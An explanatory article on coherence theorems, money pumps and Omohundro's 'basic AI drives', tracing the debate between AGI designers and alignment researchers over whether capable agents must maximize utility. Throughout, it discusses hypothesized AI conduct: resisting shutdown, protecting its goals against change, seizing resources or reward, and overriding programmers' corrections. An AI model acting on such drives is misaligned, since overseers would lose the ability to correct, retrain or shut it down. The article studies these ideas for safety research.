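# The utility-function objection to AI drives: its return in the coherence debates after 2018

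## The argument from coherence to AI drives

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2007 and 2008 that a capable enough AI system of almost any design will end up behaving as if it were maximizing a utility function, a numerical score over outcomes. He argued that such a system will then tend to resist shutdown, guard its goals and gather resources, whatever the score measures, and he called these tendencies "basic AI drives". The utility-function objection came from people who were then designing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a human's. They objected that their systems would not run on utility functions. From 2018, researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, raised related doubts about the mathematics behind Omohundro's argument.

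Both rounds concern whether being a capable agent implies having dangerous goals. If it does, anyone can predict trouble from a system's capability without looking at how the system works. If it does not, the danger depends on which goals designers or training put into the system, and anyone arguing for concern has to explain how dangerous goals would get there.

### Utility, outcomes and goals

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with a higher number for an outcome the agent prefers. The agent's choices depend only on how these numbers compare, so doubling every number or adding a million to each would not change what it chooses. When outcomes are uncertain, expected utility is the average of their utilities, weighted by probability. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky, 2017) gives the example of someone who values an apple at 1, an orange at 2 and a plum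 at 0.5. A stranger offers to take one apple and flip a coin, then give the person an orange on heads or three plums on tails. The gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75, which is more than the 1 from keeping the apple, so this person should trade.

An expected utility maximizer is an agent whose choices always have the highest expected utility for some utility function. The definition concerns only choices, so an agent can satisfy it without storing any numbers, much as a thrown ball follows a parabola without solving an equation.

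Much depends on what counts as an outcome. A world state describes the world at one time, for example, that the agent has an apple and nine coins. A history, or trajectory, is the full sequence of observations and actions up to a given time, for example, that the agent had a banana, paid a coin, and received an apple. A utility function over final states can depend on whether the agent ends up with the apple. A utility function over histories can also depend on how the agent got it, so far more behavior can be described as maximizing one. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, used this flexibility to fit a utility function to any behavior.

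"Goal-directed" has no agreed formal definition. Roughly, a goal-directed system steers the world towards certain outcomes across varied circumstances. For example, a delivery robot is goal-directed if it finds another route when a street is closed. A robot that repeats a fixed list of turns is not goal-directed, because it would drive into the barrier, even if both robots reach the address when the street is open.

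### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The mathematics comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who in the 1940s worked out when an agent's preferences fit an expected utility calculation. Their theorem deals with lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Write X ≿ Y when the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and X ≻ Y when it strictly prefers X. The expression pX + (1 − p)Z stands for a lottery that yields X with probability p and Z otherwise. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, gives the four axioms as follows:

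- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries. For all X and Y, X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X. If both hold, the agent is indifferent.
- Transitivity: comparisons chain together. If X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z.
- Independence: mixing the same third lottery into both options does not reverse a preference. If X ≻ Y and 0 < p < 1, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z.
- Continuity: no outcome is so good or so bad that it swamps every probability. If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then there are probabilities p and q strictly between 0 and 1 such that pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Z.

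An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that

X ≿ Y exactly when Σ P(o in X) · u(o) ≥ Σ P(o in Y) · u(o),

where each sum runs over the possible outcomes o.

The theorem gives a compact representation of an agent's preferences. Ten outcomes make 45 pairs and infinitely many lotteries, so nobody could write out the preferences one comparison at a time, but if the axioms hold, ten numbers settle every comparison. The theorem assumes that the preferences satisfy the axioms. It does not specify what the preferences are about or where they came from, and, as Thornley points out, exploitation and waste do not appear in it either. Anyone who wants to conclude that a future AI will maximize expected utility needs a separate reason to think it will satisfy the axioms, and the usual one is the money pump argument.

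### A money pump with three fruits

Suppose an agent prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry, and a cherry to an apple, and will pay one coin to swap a fruit for one it prefers. It starts with an apple and 10 coins, and a trader makes it three offers.

| Trade | Gives up | Receives | Coins left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | apple | 10 |
| 1 | apple and 1 coin | cherry | 9 |
| 2 | cherry and 1 coin | banana | 8 |
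| 3 | banana and 1 coin | apple | 7 |

The agent liked every trade, and it now has the same apple and 7 coins. If it had refused all three offers, it would still have the apple and all 10 coins. Decision theorists call its strategy dominated, meaning that another available strategy does better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. No utility function fits these preferences, because the apple's number would have to be higher than the banana's, the banana's higher than the cherry's, and the cherry's higher than the apple's.

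This version works only on an agent that judges each offer as if it were the last. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson considers an agent that knows the trader's whole plan. It can see that accepting the second trade will lead to the third, which would leave it with an apple and 7 coins. It would rather keep the cherry, so it avoids the pump by stopping after one trade, with a cherry and 9 coins.

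Gustafsson repairs the argument by putting the payment first. The trader begins by offering to stop trading for one coin, which would leave the agent with its apple. If the agent declines, the trader offers a free swap for a banana, and if it declines that too, a free swap for a cherry. The agent reasons backwards. It would accept the last offer because it prefers a cherry to an apple. The middle offer is therefore a choice between a banana and a cherry, and it would take the banana. That makes the first offer a choice between an apple with 9 coins and a banana with 10. Since the agent prefers apples to bananas by at least a coin, it pays to keep an apple it already owns, even though it foresees every later offer.

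Both versions assume that the agent cares about the fruit and coins it ends up with. An agent that enjoys trading for its own sake would be satisfied to have paid three coins for three trades. The pump also gives an agent a reason to avoid only cyclic preferences, which is a weaker requirement than transitivity and much weaker than all four axioms together. Gustafsson offers further pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, but only something close to a pump for continuity. Thornley disputes that any pump would force an AI to have complete preferences.

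### Omohundro's argument step by step

Omohundro made his case in two papers, *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007) and *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). The second appeared in the proceedings of the first AGI conference in February 2008. He also presented the argument in two talks, which he posted as *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007) and *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). His running example is a chess-playing robot.

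The argument assumes, rather than shows, that an intelligent system has a goal. At the AGI conference, Omohundro defined an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. He added that the goal could be anything, and that it made no difference whether engineers built the system from neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. His chess example in the Summit talk also assumes a particular kind of goal, since the program's utility might be the total number of games it wins in a given future. That utility depends on what happens after the current game, which would have hardly any bearing on a program that only ranks the moves on the board.

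Omohundro derives self-improvement from the system's goal. A system that can rewrite its own code gains from a faster algorithm for the rest of its existence, so almost any goal gives it a reason to look for one. But self-modification is risky, because a change that subtly altered the goal would do lasting damage by the system's present standards. The system therefore has reason to study itself closely before changing anything. It also has reason to write its goals down clearly, because its designers may have left them implicit in an algorithm, and later versions can only serve them if the current version makes them plain.

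The next step uses coherence to get from goals to a utility function. Goals conflict in real situations, so a robot meant to play both chess and checkers needs some way to weigh one against the other. Omohundro argues that a system that doesn't weigh them as an expected utility maximizer would has what he calls vulnerabilities, which are ways of using up resources with no benefit by its own standards. His example is a driver who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley, and so drives round the Bay Area forever. Omohundro says he reframed the theorem this way because it is hard to argue that an AI with a complicated origin will happen to obey a list of axioms, and easier to argue that it will lose something by disobeying them.

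Omohundro then has to explain why AI systems would be more consistent than people and animals, who get by despite being irrational in many ways. He describes a bird that mistook its reflection in his family's car bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours every day for a month. Natural selection had never removed this weakness because the bird's ancestors had never encountered a shiny bumper. Evolution and market competition correct only the mistakes that circumstances expose, whereas a self-improving system can search its own design for mistakes that nobody has exploited yet. Omohundro says the system will remove its irrationalities if doing so doesn't take too many resources, a condition that later summaries often drop.

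This step yields consistency among preferences but adds no new ones. It depends on preferences the agent already has, because the driver wastes fuel only if he wants to be in a city rather than on the road. Thornley traces the claim about exploitation to the 2007 paper and also finds a gap in the derivation, because Omohundro does not address completeness.

Once the system has an explicit utility function, it has reason to protect it. If someone replaced the function, all the system's later behavior would serve something else, which is nearly always a bad result by the current function's measure. Omohundro lists three exceptions. A utility function might refer to its own stored value, so that overwriting it is the best way to satisfy it. It might take up so much memory that deleting unused parts is worthwhile. Or a system might deliberately add a taste for revenge to its utility function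 and show it to rivals as a deterrent, a case he credits to Carl Shulman.

The last two drives are self-protection and the pursuit of resources. A robot that has been turned off can't win any more games, so it has reason to prevent anyone from turning it off. Nearly every goal is easier to reach with more space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do work), so the robot also has reason to acquire these, with no built-in concern for whoever has them now. Omohundro defines the drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In the Summit talk he acknowledges that designers could give a system goals with built-in limits on resources, though he expects the pressure to acquire them to remain.

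These last steps need very little of the mathematics. A robot whose goal is to win as many games as possible has a reason to avoid shutdown whether or not its preferences satisfy the independence axiom, because the drives come from the assumed goal and the ability to plan. The coherence argument extends the conclusion to systems whose designers never wrote down a utility function, by giving a reason for such systems to acquire one. The AGI designers later rejected this part of the argument.

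In a later paper, *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational*, Omohundro (2013) argues that a system need not reform itself, since its makers will push it towards rational behavior for their own purposes. He asks the reader to imagine designing Israel's Iron Dome missile defense, where mistakes can kill people and the designers have every reason to optimize the system as far as they can.

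### Yudkowsky's restatement

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, wrote *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* for Arbital, a site that published explanations of mathematics and AI alignment. It appeared on the forum LessWrong in 2019, and many alignment researchers know the argument in this form. Yudkowsky begins with the fair question of why an AI would care that expected utility is popular in textbooks. He answers, through a series of examples, that an agent that cannot be seen as having consistent utilities must be defeating itself somewhere.

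Yudkowsky's first example is a money pump that relies on circular preferences over pizza toppings. A later example doesn't need circular preferences. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, three fewer apples than she started with, because she gave four apples for each orange and then traded two oranges away for only two and three apples. If no single exchange rate explains all her trades, some other set of trades would have left her with more fruit. Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible with a fixed budget. Leaving aside options too large for the remaining budget, his spending must fit some consistent price per life, or he could save more people by spending the money differently. This is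 true even if he finds the idea of such a price repugnant and never thinks of a number.

For uncertain outcomes, Yudkowsky adapts the Allais paradox, a finding about how people choose between gambles. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. Most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If the utility of nothing is 0, the first preference requires u($1m) > 0.9 × u($5m), and the second requires 0.45 × u($5m) > 0.5 × u($1m), which is the same inequality reversed. The second pair of gambles is the first pair played only if a coin lands heads, so a trader can take money from an agent with both preferences. Before the flip, the agent pays a penny to turn a switch from the safe gamble to the risky one. If the coin lands heads, it pays another penny to turn the switch back.

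Yudkowsky argues that if humans cannot catch a powerful AI wasting what it values, its behavior will look to them roughly like expected utility maximization. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* supports this by arguing that whatever process made the AI so capable will have removed the blunders humans could spot. Unlike Omohundro, Yudkowsky does not predict that an AI will rewrite itself around an explicit utility function. The objection that AGI will not contain a utility function therefore does not apply to his version, which does not require one.

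Yudkowsky acknowledges several limits to his restatement. He writes in a footnote that his demonstrations are "intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist" rather than theorems. For the real argument, he refers readers to the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which he says he cannot reduce to a simple demonstration. He also states repeatedly that logic does not require the administrator to want lives saved, or Alice to want fruit. Each example begins with someone who wants a definite kind of thing and has a limited supply of it. The essay argues only for coherence and refers readers elsewhere for the claim that advanced agents converge on strategies such as gathering resources, so a reader who takes coherence alone as proof of danger goes beyond its argument.

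### Timeline, 2007–2026

- 2007: Omohundro speaks at the Singularity Summit in September and posts *The Basic AI Drives* in November.
- 2008: The paper appears in print. From then until about 2014, AGI designers object that real systems will not have a utility function at their center.
- 2012: The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, states the instrumental convergence thesis, that many different final goals make the same intermediate goals useful. He pairs it with the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.
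- 2013: Omohundro publishes the version based on designers' incentives.
- 2017: Yudkowsky writes his essay for Arbital.
- 2018: Shah argues that coherence does not entail goal-directed behavior.
- 2021: The research group AI Impacts replies in March with *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. In April it publishes *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), which limits the claim to systems that have some goal-directedness to begin with.
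- 2022: Gustafsson publishes his book-length defense of money pumps as arguments about rationality.
- 2023: Thornley argues in February that the theorems alignment researchers had been citing do not show what they were cited for.
- 2026: The argument is still live on LessWrong, where a post of March 8, *On the Independence Axiom*, links back to Yudkowsky's essay.

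## The objection of 2008–2014 and the answers it got

Several of Omohundro's critics between 2008 and 2014 built AI systems themselves, and they thought he was describing a machine that nobody would build. Others argued with his defenders on internet forums. Between them they made three separate claims:

- An AGI will not contain a utility function. This is a claim about design: no part of the program will score outcomes and pick the action with the best expected score.
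- An AGI will not behave as if it had a utility function, whatever its design.
- An AGI's goals will not be walled off from its understanding. A system clever enough to be dangerous will also grasp what its designers meant, and this knowledge will shape what it does.

Any of these claims could be true while the others are false. As far as anyone knows, people have no utility function stored in their brains, yet economists can often predict what they will buy by treating them as if they did. A program with an explicit utility function could still respect its designers' intentions if the function gave a high score to doing so. Both the critics and the people who answered them often treated these claims as one.

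### Loosemore's two kinds of AI

Richard Loosemore, a researcher at Wells College in New York State, gave the fullest version of the designers' case in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), a paper for a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The nanny is an imaginary AI assigned to maximize human pleasure, which it does by putting everyone on a dopamine drip. Loosemore argues that such stories, and Omohundro's drives, seem believable only to people who assume one kind of design, which he calls Canonical Logical AI.

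A Canonical Logical AI stores its knowledge in symbols that each stand for something identifiable in the world. It combines these symbols logically into statements, each with a degree of truth. Its goals are statements of the same kind, and it breaks each goal into subgoals. It uses an expected utility function to score possible states of the world and aims for the highest score. Loosemore sees this design as an extension of the planning programs that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described in 1963. In later forum comments he called it a "utility-function-based goal stack". A stack is a list of tasks in which the program finishes the top one before returning to the one beneath.

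Loosemore's alternative is a "swarm relaxation" system. Its basic elements need not stand for anything in particular, and each has active machinery of its own. Many weak constraints connect the elements, which keep adjusting their states until they satisfy as many constraints as they can. The system's goals, like its knowledge, would be spread over many constraints. It might calculate some utilities, but they would not decide what it did. Loosemore places this design closer to neural networks than to logic-based AI.

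The two designs could reach different decisions in the nanny example. A logical AI compares plans by their pleasure scores and might choose the drip. In a relaxation system, the drip would fit the constraint that people should feel pleasure but conflict with many others: people refuse drips, contented people usually get up and do things, and the person who gave the instruction is shouting at the nanny to stop. The plan fails because it fits so badly with the rest of the system's knowledge, although no single constraint rules it out.

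Loosemore then counts the examples of each kind. Nobody had built a Canonical Logical AI with anything like human abilities, so there was no behavior to study. He counts people as swarm relaxation intelligences, and there were about seven billion of them. The existence of people is good evidence for the claim about design, since it shows that general intelligence does not need a utility function at its center. It is much weaker evidence that such systems are safe, because people are all variations on a single design, and they do avoid death and accumulate resources, although most stop well short of what Omohundro feared.

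About a year after the symposium, in a forum discussion of the paper, Loosemore put the objection more bluntly. He said that some people could not imagine controlling an AI except with a utility function and a goal stack, while a fairly large community of AI builders thought such a system so unworkable that no real AI would ever use it. He had 25 years' experience and had rejected the approach in the mid-1980s. He added that the AI builders at the symposium had all told him they would never consider using it, and that the AGI designers Ben Goertzel, Peter Voss and Monica Anderson accepted his paper's reasoning.

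When another participant asked what these builders used in its place, Loosemore answered that most had planning engines with several goals, plus a lot of improvised machinery that checked the plans. His own approach resembled an image-recognition network running backwards. A few abstract elements activate more and more detailed ones, while everything the system knows about the context acts on the plan as it forms. He also acknowledged that most of the AGI researchers he knew had not yet reached the stage of having to think about motivation. Their testimony is therefore good evidence of what they disliked and planned to avoid, but weaker evidence of what a finished AGI would need.

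Omohundro's side had no finished system to cite as evidence either. Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed his prediction in a paper for the proceedings of a 2012 AGI conference and classed it as resting on philosophical arguments and expert judgement. The LessWrong post *AI prediction case study 5* presents their assessment.

### The answer that a system need only act as if it had one

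The most direct answer to the claim about design was that Omohundro had never denied it. In a LessWrong discussion from around 2013, one participant pointed out that Omohundro assumes only that an AGI can understand the economic argument for acting as if it had a utility function, not that it will have one. The participant added that Omohundro's 2007 paper makes this clearer than his better-known one.

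That is a fair reading of Omohundro, so a designer cannot refute him just by describing a different architecture. Even a system made of weak constraints could notice that it was wasting something it wanted. But the answer does not show that an arbitrary AGI could change whatever part of itself caused the waste, or would find the change worth the effort.

The critic in that discussion accepted the correction and attacked the assumption about goals instead. He was thinking of an AGI built as a "heuristic soup", a mixture of rules of thumb with no overall theory behind it. Such a system might play chess superbly without having the goal of winning in the sense that a person or even a bird has goals. If its circumstances changed slightly, it might end up solving a different problem with similar mathematics without detecting the difference.

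He also questioned Omohundro's suggestion that a chess program's utility might be the total number of games it wins. He thought programmers would more likely have it maximize the percentage of games won, given the games it expects to play and the computing resources it has been allotted. Suppose a program has 100 games to play and expects to win 90. If its utility is the total number of wins, another 100 games at that rate would double its score, so it has a reason to find more opponents and stay switched on. If its utility is the percentage, the extra games leave the score at 90%. A program can therefore maximize a utility function without having a reason to keep playing forever. The critic admitted that Omohundro's example had made things easy for him, and he offered a harder case, a system that trades shares to maximize a company's profits. He asked whether programmers could give that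 system a robust concept of profit at all.

The defender replied that a system without strongly goal-directed behavior would be at best an early prototype of an AGI, and that even a machine that only answers questions needs the goal of answering them accurately. He noted that people are themselves heuristic soups and have goals, so heuristics can evidently produce goals. He also said nobody knew whether a goal-directed AGI would be easier to build from rules of thumb or from mathematics. This reply relies largely on the definition of AGI, where the original argument relied on coherence. If a system must have goals to count as an AGI, then every AGI has goals, but the definition does not settle how far into the future those goals reach.

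Other writers on Omohundro's side did have an explicit utility function in mind. In a 2012 chapter on machine ethics, Luke Muehlhauser and Helm described a goal system that runs on one. Muehlhauser was then at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky also worked. His 2011 list of open problems in AI safety, *So You Want to Save the World*, treats a utility function as something designers might want, because without one people would find it hard to predict what an AI would do, including whether it would be friendly. Muehlhauser thus accepted that an AGI might lack a utility function, but he saw this as a problem. Loosemore's criticism of people who assumed a utility function therefore applied to some writers, even though Omohundro's own argument did not need one.

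### Wasted resources, and where goals come from

The answer about waste appeared almost as soon as the paper was in print. In 2008, a reader commenting on one of Yudkowsky's blog posts objected to Omohundro's argument. The reader said that an AI able to rewrite itself could also rewrite its goals, so nobody could infer its later behavior from its present goals. The reader added that microeconomic theory makes assumptions that do not hold for people and might not hold for sentient machines. The drives on Omohundro's list also looked so human that the reader suspected him of projecting human motives onto machines. The reader thought the paper reflected none of the enormous variety of possible minds.

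Tim Tyler, who defended Omohundro on the forums for years, replied that people have many of the vulnerabilities Omohundro describes and are generally worse off for them. He argued that AIs would come closer to the economist's rational agent because otherwise they would use up their resources without reaching their goals. They could delete those goals but would not want to. Tyler agreed that some utility functions would not produce the drives. For example, an AI whose utility function included a clause making it turn itself off in 2100 would not expand forever. He thought other drives were harder to remove, and invited readers to think of a utility function that lets people switch the AI off without also making the AI want to switch itself off.

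Neither the reply nor Omohundro's argument explains why a system would want anything. Tyler said that designers' choice of utility functions was outside the paper's scope.

*Why would an AI try to figure out its goals?*, a 2011 LessWrong thread, was about this gap. Omohundro had written that a system will want to make its implicit goals explicit so that later versions preserve them. The thread described an AI built from "shallow insights", with no goal-directed architecture, whose decisions happened to be ones people could interpret as serving certain goals, and it questioned why such an AI would try to stabilize those goals. It suggested that people talk about discovering their true goals because they think in words and have the word "goal", and that an AI that acted semi-haphazardly might continue to do so after acquiring a lot of computing power.

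One commenter called Omohundro's argument correct in the way that "P implies P" is correct. He thought it assumed a system with certain properties and then concluded that the system would have them. Another asked what would happen if someone added general intelligence to Watson, the IBM program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. He could not see why Watson would want to protect its quiz skills or care if somebody turned it off.

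The defenders gave two main replies. Tyler argued that an agent has to predict the consequences of its actions, so it needs a model of the world. The agent is an important part of its own surroundings, so the model will include the agent, and a neat model of the agent will include its goals. This explains how a system might come to know its goals, but not why it would then protect them.

Another commenter tried to supply that reason by defining an agent as something whose actions tend to bring about a future that scores well by certain goals. The agent's own later design is a part of the future that it can easily influence. If it turned into an agent with different goals, the future would turn out differently, and by this definition it would not have been an agent with the original goals in the first place. A critic replied that an agent might build a successor without ever working out the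 successor's goals, just as someone can construct a composite number without specifying its factors. The commenter agreed that the goals need not be explicit and held that they only have to stay roughly the same, which is a weaker claim than Omohundro's.

Wei Dai, a cryptographer and regular LessWrong contributor, argued that all known examples and theories of general intelligence involve goals, and that human designers were unlikely to stumble on anything else. The thread's author mentioned simulated evolution, and copying small pieces of human brains into a computer and prodding them. He added that a lobotomized person can have a normal IQ and very little goal-directedness. After the two continued the discussion in private, the author reported their conclusion that a self-improving AI built from shallow insights would not necessarily reach a point where its values froze, contrary to what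 Yudkowsky had written. They also concluded that a narrow AI with no drive to stabilize its values could still destroy humanity, for example if it was good enough at nanotechnology. The author considered the matter settled and probably minor.

Their conclusion gave up part of the argument from coherence but still held that AI systems could be dangerous. If a system can be dangerous without ever making its goals consistent, the designers' objection offers little reassurance. But the danger then no longer follows from intelligence alone, so anyone arguing that a particular system is dangerous has to explain what it can do and what it would do with those abilities.

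*No basic AI drives*, a LessWrong post from about the same time, took the objection further. Writers on AI risk insisted that an AGI would not be friendly unless its designers made it so, because friendliness is complicated and does not appear by accident. The post argued that unlimited self-improvement and taking over the world are also complicated, so they should not appear by accident either. In its example, an AI told to reach Africa, but not how, might wait for continental drift to carry it there. Only a person would find this stupid, because the machine has infinite patience unless somebody makes it care about time.

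The replies to the Africa example show how much the drives depend on assumptions about the system. One commenter gave the AI a utility of 100 for being in Africa and a 0.00001% chance per year of breaking down or being destroyed. If it waits a year, it loses 100 × 0.0000001 = 0.00001 units of expected utility. An expected utility maximizer with nothing to weigh against even this tiny loss would leave now. Tyler suggested that an AI with no time limit might start by making sure that both it and Africa survived, for instance by building defenses against meteorites, even though nobody would have put meteorite defense into its utility function.

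The author accepted the calculation for a full-blown expected utility maximizer with goals detailed enough to be useful in the real world. He thought people would have used some less sophisticated AI to cause a catastrophe long before anyone could build such a maximizer. Wei Dai and the other thread's author ended up with similar views.

Other commenters questioned the idea of drawing an AI at random from all possible designs. One noted that the AI waiting for continental drift certainly exists among possible programs, but is indistinguishable from a program that does nothing. The commenter added that people write programs for a purpose, and an ambitious programmer would probably include a function that looks for better options. Another thought it hardly mattered if 999 early AGIs never improved themselves, as long as one did. These commenters gave up Omohundro's claim about systems of almost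 any design and relied instead on what human designers are likely to do. Omohundro made a similar change to his argument in 2013.

Another argument in the 2011 thread was that people pursue their goals only within limits. A person who wants to make dinner will not kill a neighbor and fry his liver with onions, even if the cupboard is empty. The critic who gave this example concluded that what people call a goal is an approximation that works within a certain range, as Newton's physics does, and not a goal in the sense that decision theory requires. He argued that Omohundro had applied the approximation outside that range. He compared this to measuring how fast the air speeds up when a man sneezes and concluding that the man will blow the Earth out of orbit within thirty seconds.

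Tyler answered that maximizing something under constraints is very similar to maximizing a different function that includes the constraints as penalties. If d is the quality of the dinner and h the harm done to neighbors, a cook who refuses to do any harm behaves much like one who maximizes d − M × h for some enormous number M. Limits are therefore compatible with utility functions. But the second cook also leaves the neighbors alone, so whether a utility function is dangerous depends on whether it includes the penalty, and we can't learn that just from knowing that the function exists.

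A programmer who had worked on computer graphics raised another objection on a forum. He thought it slightly silly to give every option a number. If one future is better than another in every respect, a person simply takes it. Someone who prefers ice cream to cake but coffee to tea stops to think about the trade-off when choosing between vanilla ice cream with tea and chocolate cake with coffee. The programmer argued that calculating a full score for each option before comparing them is slow. His objection was about computing time, and a system that compared options his way might still end up with complete preferences once it had finished comparing them. He did not argue that it could leave some pairs of options permanently unranked.

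### Goals and understanding

The claim that an AI's goals would not be separate from its understanding goes back to an argument between Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. Yudkowsky imagined training a neural network to recognize smiling faces and making a superintelligence pursue whatever the network classified as a smile. The superintelligence might then fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. In 2006 Hibbard replied that this makes the AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a tiny smiley face from a human one. A later forum commenter pointed out that the story assumes an AI has an intelligent part and a separate part that has the goals. People are not divided this way, since they sometimes fail to do what they had firmly decided to do.

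Loosemore turned this into a general argument. A Canonical Logical AI would know that its conclusions can be wrong, because it would know that many of its abstract symbols have no clear meaning, that new information can overturn its beliefs, that its probabilities contain errors, and that it often has to cut a search short. Yet the nanny in the story carries on with the drip plan even after its programmers tell it that the plan is the result of an error. Loosemore says that it must be following a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", which contradicts what it knows about itself, and that no intelligent system could tolerate the contradiction. He thinks it would most likely redesign itself as a swarm relaxation system. He then applies the same reasoning to Omohundro's drives. He argues that only an AI that thought itself infallible could pursue efficiency so fanatically, and that the drives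 are "moot" because the doctrine is incoherent.

Loosemore quotes a reply that Yudkowsky had given in 2011. Yudkowsky argued that nothing in an AI exists apart from its code, so there is no ghost in the machine, as people imagine, to read through the code and overrule the parts it dislikes. He thought it an extremely good idea to include code that checks the AI's motivation against what the programmers intended, but warned that this code can also go wrong. For example, an AI that had to maximize the programmers' satisfaction with its code might do best by rewiring their brains.

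Loosemore found it odd that an AI meant to check with its programmers before acting would rewire them first. Whether it would do so depends on how the check works. An instruction to maximize the programmers' satisfaction gives the AI a reason to alter them, but an instruction to do nothing until the programmers, as they are now, have approved the plan does not. Yudkowsky had the first kind of instruction in mind and Loosemore the second. Neither showed that designers would manage to write the kind they wanted.

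Loosemore also treats two kinds of mistake as one. He has the programmers tell the nanny that a design error which makes it act against their intentions is "a perfect example" of the reasoning errors it knows it can make. If the nanny has miscalculated how much pleasure the drip would produce, it has a reason to listen by its own standards. But if the calculation is right and the programmers are objecting that pleasure was the wrong target, the nanny can believe them and still have no reason within its goal to stop, unless that goal refers to what they intended. Omohundro's drives don't require infallibility either. A chess robot that doubts its own reasoning will still expect to win more games if it stays switched on.

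Loosemore ends by predicting, like Omohundro, that a badly designed AI would notice its flaw and repair it. He expects the result to be a safe machine, whereas Omohundro expects a utility maximizer. Both arguments depend on the system having a reason to care about the flaw.

In the later forum discussion, a participant challenged Loosemore's proposal to spread an AI's goals over many constraints. An AI that had to satisfy every contextual constraint might never do anything, because no plan satisfies them all. An AI that gave the constraints the wrong weights might sterilize everyone to please people who believe in voluntary human extinction. The participant expected Loosemore to answer that the AI would somehow find the right weights. Loosemore had said that once others gave up on the simpler designs, he would be ready to discuss how a system using as many constraints as possible might fail.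 His design removes the single instruction that can go disastrously wrong, but someone or something still has to set the weights.

### Ethics, competition and unpredictability

Some AGI researchers accepted that useful intermediate goals exist but denied that they are dangerous. In 2008 Mark Waser argued that ethics is "an attractor in the space of intelligent behavior", because cooperation and trade help with almost any goal. J. Storrs Hall had made a similar argument in 2007. Neither argument depends on the AI lacking a utility function, since an ideal maximizer would also trade whenever trading benefited it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares replied to both in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016), using a mathematical model in which an agent cooperates only while it gains more by cooperating than by taking what it wants.

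Goertzel himself objected on different grounds. In a 2012 dialogue with Muehlhauser, he said that Omohundro's case for the drives rested on evolutionary ideas. It seemed to hold for a population of separate AIs competing for resources, but to fail for other arrangements, such as a "mindplex", his word for a mind made of several overlapping minds. Omohundro's 2007 and 2008 arguments for consistency, however, rely mainly on a system that looks for its own mistakes, which a single AI with no rivals could do. The objection therefore matters less than it would if competition were his only reason for expecting consistency.

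Benson-Tilsen and Soares also answered an objection that they attribute to Francesco Cortese (2014) and many others, that superintelligent systems are inherently unpredictable, so nobody can say anything about what they will do. They replied that a person playing against a far stronger chess program cannot predict its next move but can be very confident that the program will win. In the same way, people might foresee that a capable system will preserve itself and gather resources without foreseeing how.

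The chess example is a good answer to the claim that nothing about such a system is predictable. It does not answer the designers' objection, because it applies only to a capable system with a fixed goal, such as a program trying to win. The agent in the model also has a utility function from the start. A designer can accept the chess example and still doubt that an AGI would resemble such an agent.

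### Every agent as a utility maximizer

Tyler also held that every computable agent, meaning one whose behavior a computer could reproduce, already has a utility function. If he was right, the claim about behavior would fail completely. He said he had been making the point for years, and in 2011 he found it in a draft by Daniel Dewey. Tyler (2011) posted the abstract and a link in an online discussion group on April 25. *Learning what to value* (Dewey, 2011) appeared that August in the proceedings of an AGI conference.

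Dewey was comparing ways to design a very powerful AI that would stay well behaved. In one design, the AI maximizes a reward that comes from outside. Dewey argued in the draft that all such systems share a characteristic pattern of behavior, in that they are liable to seize control of the reward. In another design, which he called an O-maximizer in the draft and later an observation-utility maximizer, the AI applies a utility function to its whole history of actions and observations. Dewey wrote that it would be convenient to find a characteristic pattern for these systems too, but he showed why he could not.

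Let A be any agent. Write yₙ for its action at step n and yx<ₙ for all its actions and observations before that step. The agent's behavior is then a rule that gives the next action from the history so far, yₙ = A(yx<ₙ). Dewey defines a utility function for an O-maximizer as follows:

U(history) = 1 if yₙ = A(yx<ₙ) at every step n, and 0 otherwise.

The O-maximizer gets the highest utility by doing what A would do at every step. Since A could be any agent, every agent has an equivalent O-maximizer. In 2018, *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* used the same 1-or-0 construction against the argument from coherence.

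The construction works on an agent that falls for a money pump. The agent that paid three coins to get its own apple back maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to the history in which it accepts all three offers and 0 to every other history. By this measure, it has lost nothing. So Tyler could not use both of his answers at once. If every agent is a utility maximizer, no agent can be vulnerable because it fails to be one. To say that some agents waste resources, he would have to exclude utility functions like this one.

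Dewey understood that the result implies nothing about behavior, because he cited it to explain why O-maximizers have no characteristic pattern of behavior. Tyler used the result against people who said that the utility framework could not describe human beings, and he thought the draft would be useful to refer doubters to. A forum reader noticed that what seemed to be a later version of the paper no longer contained the construction.

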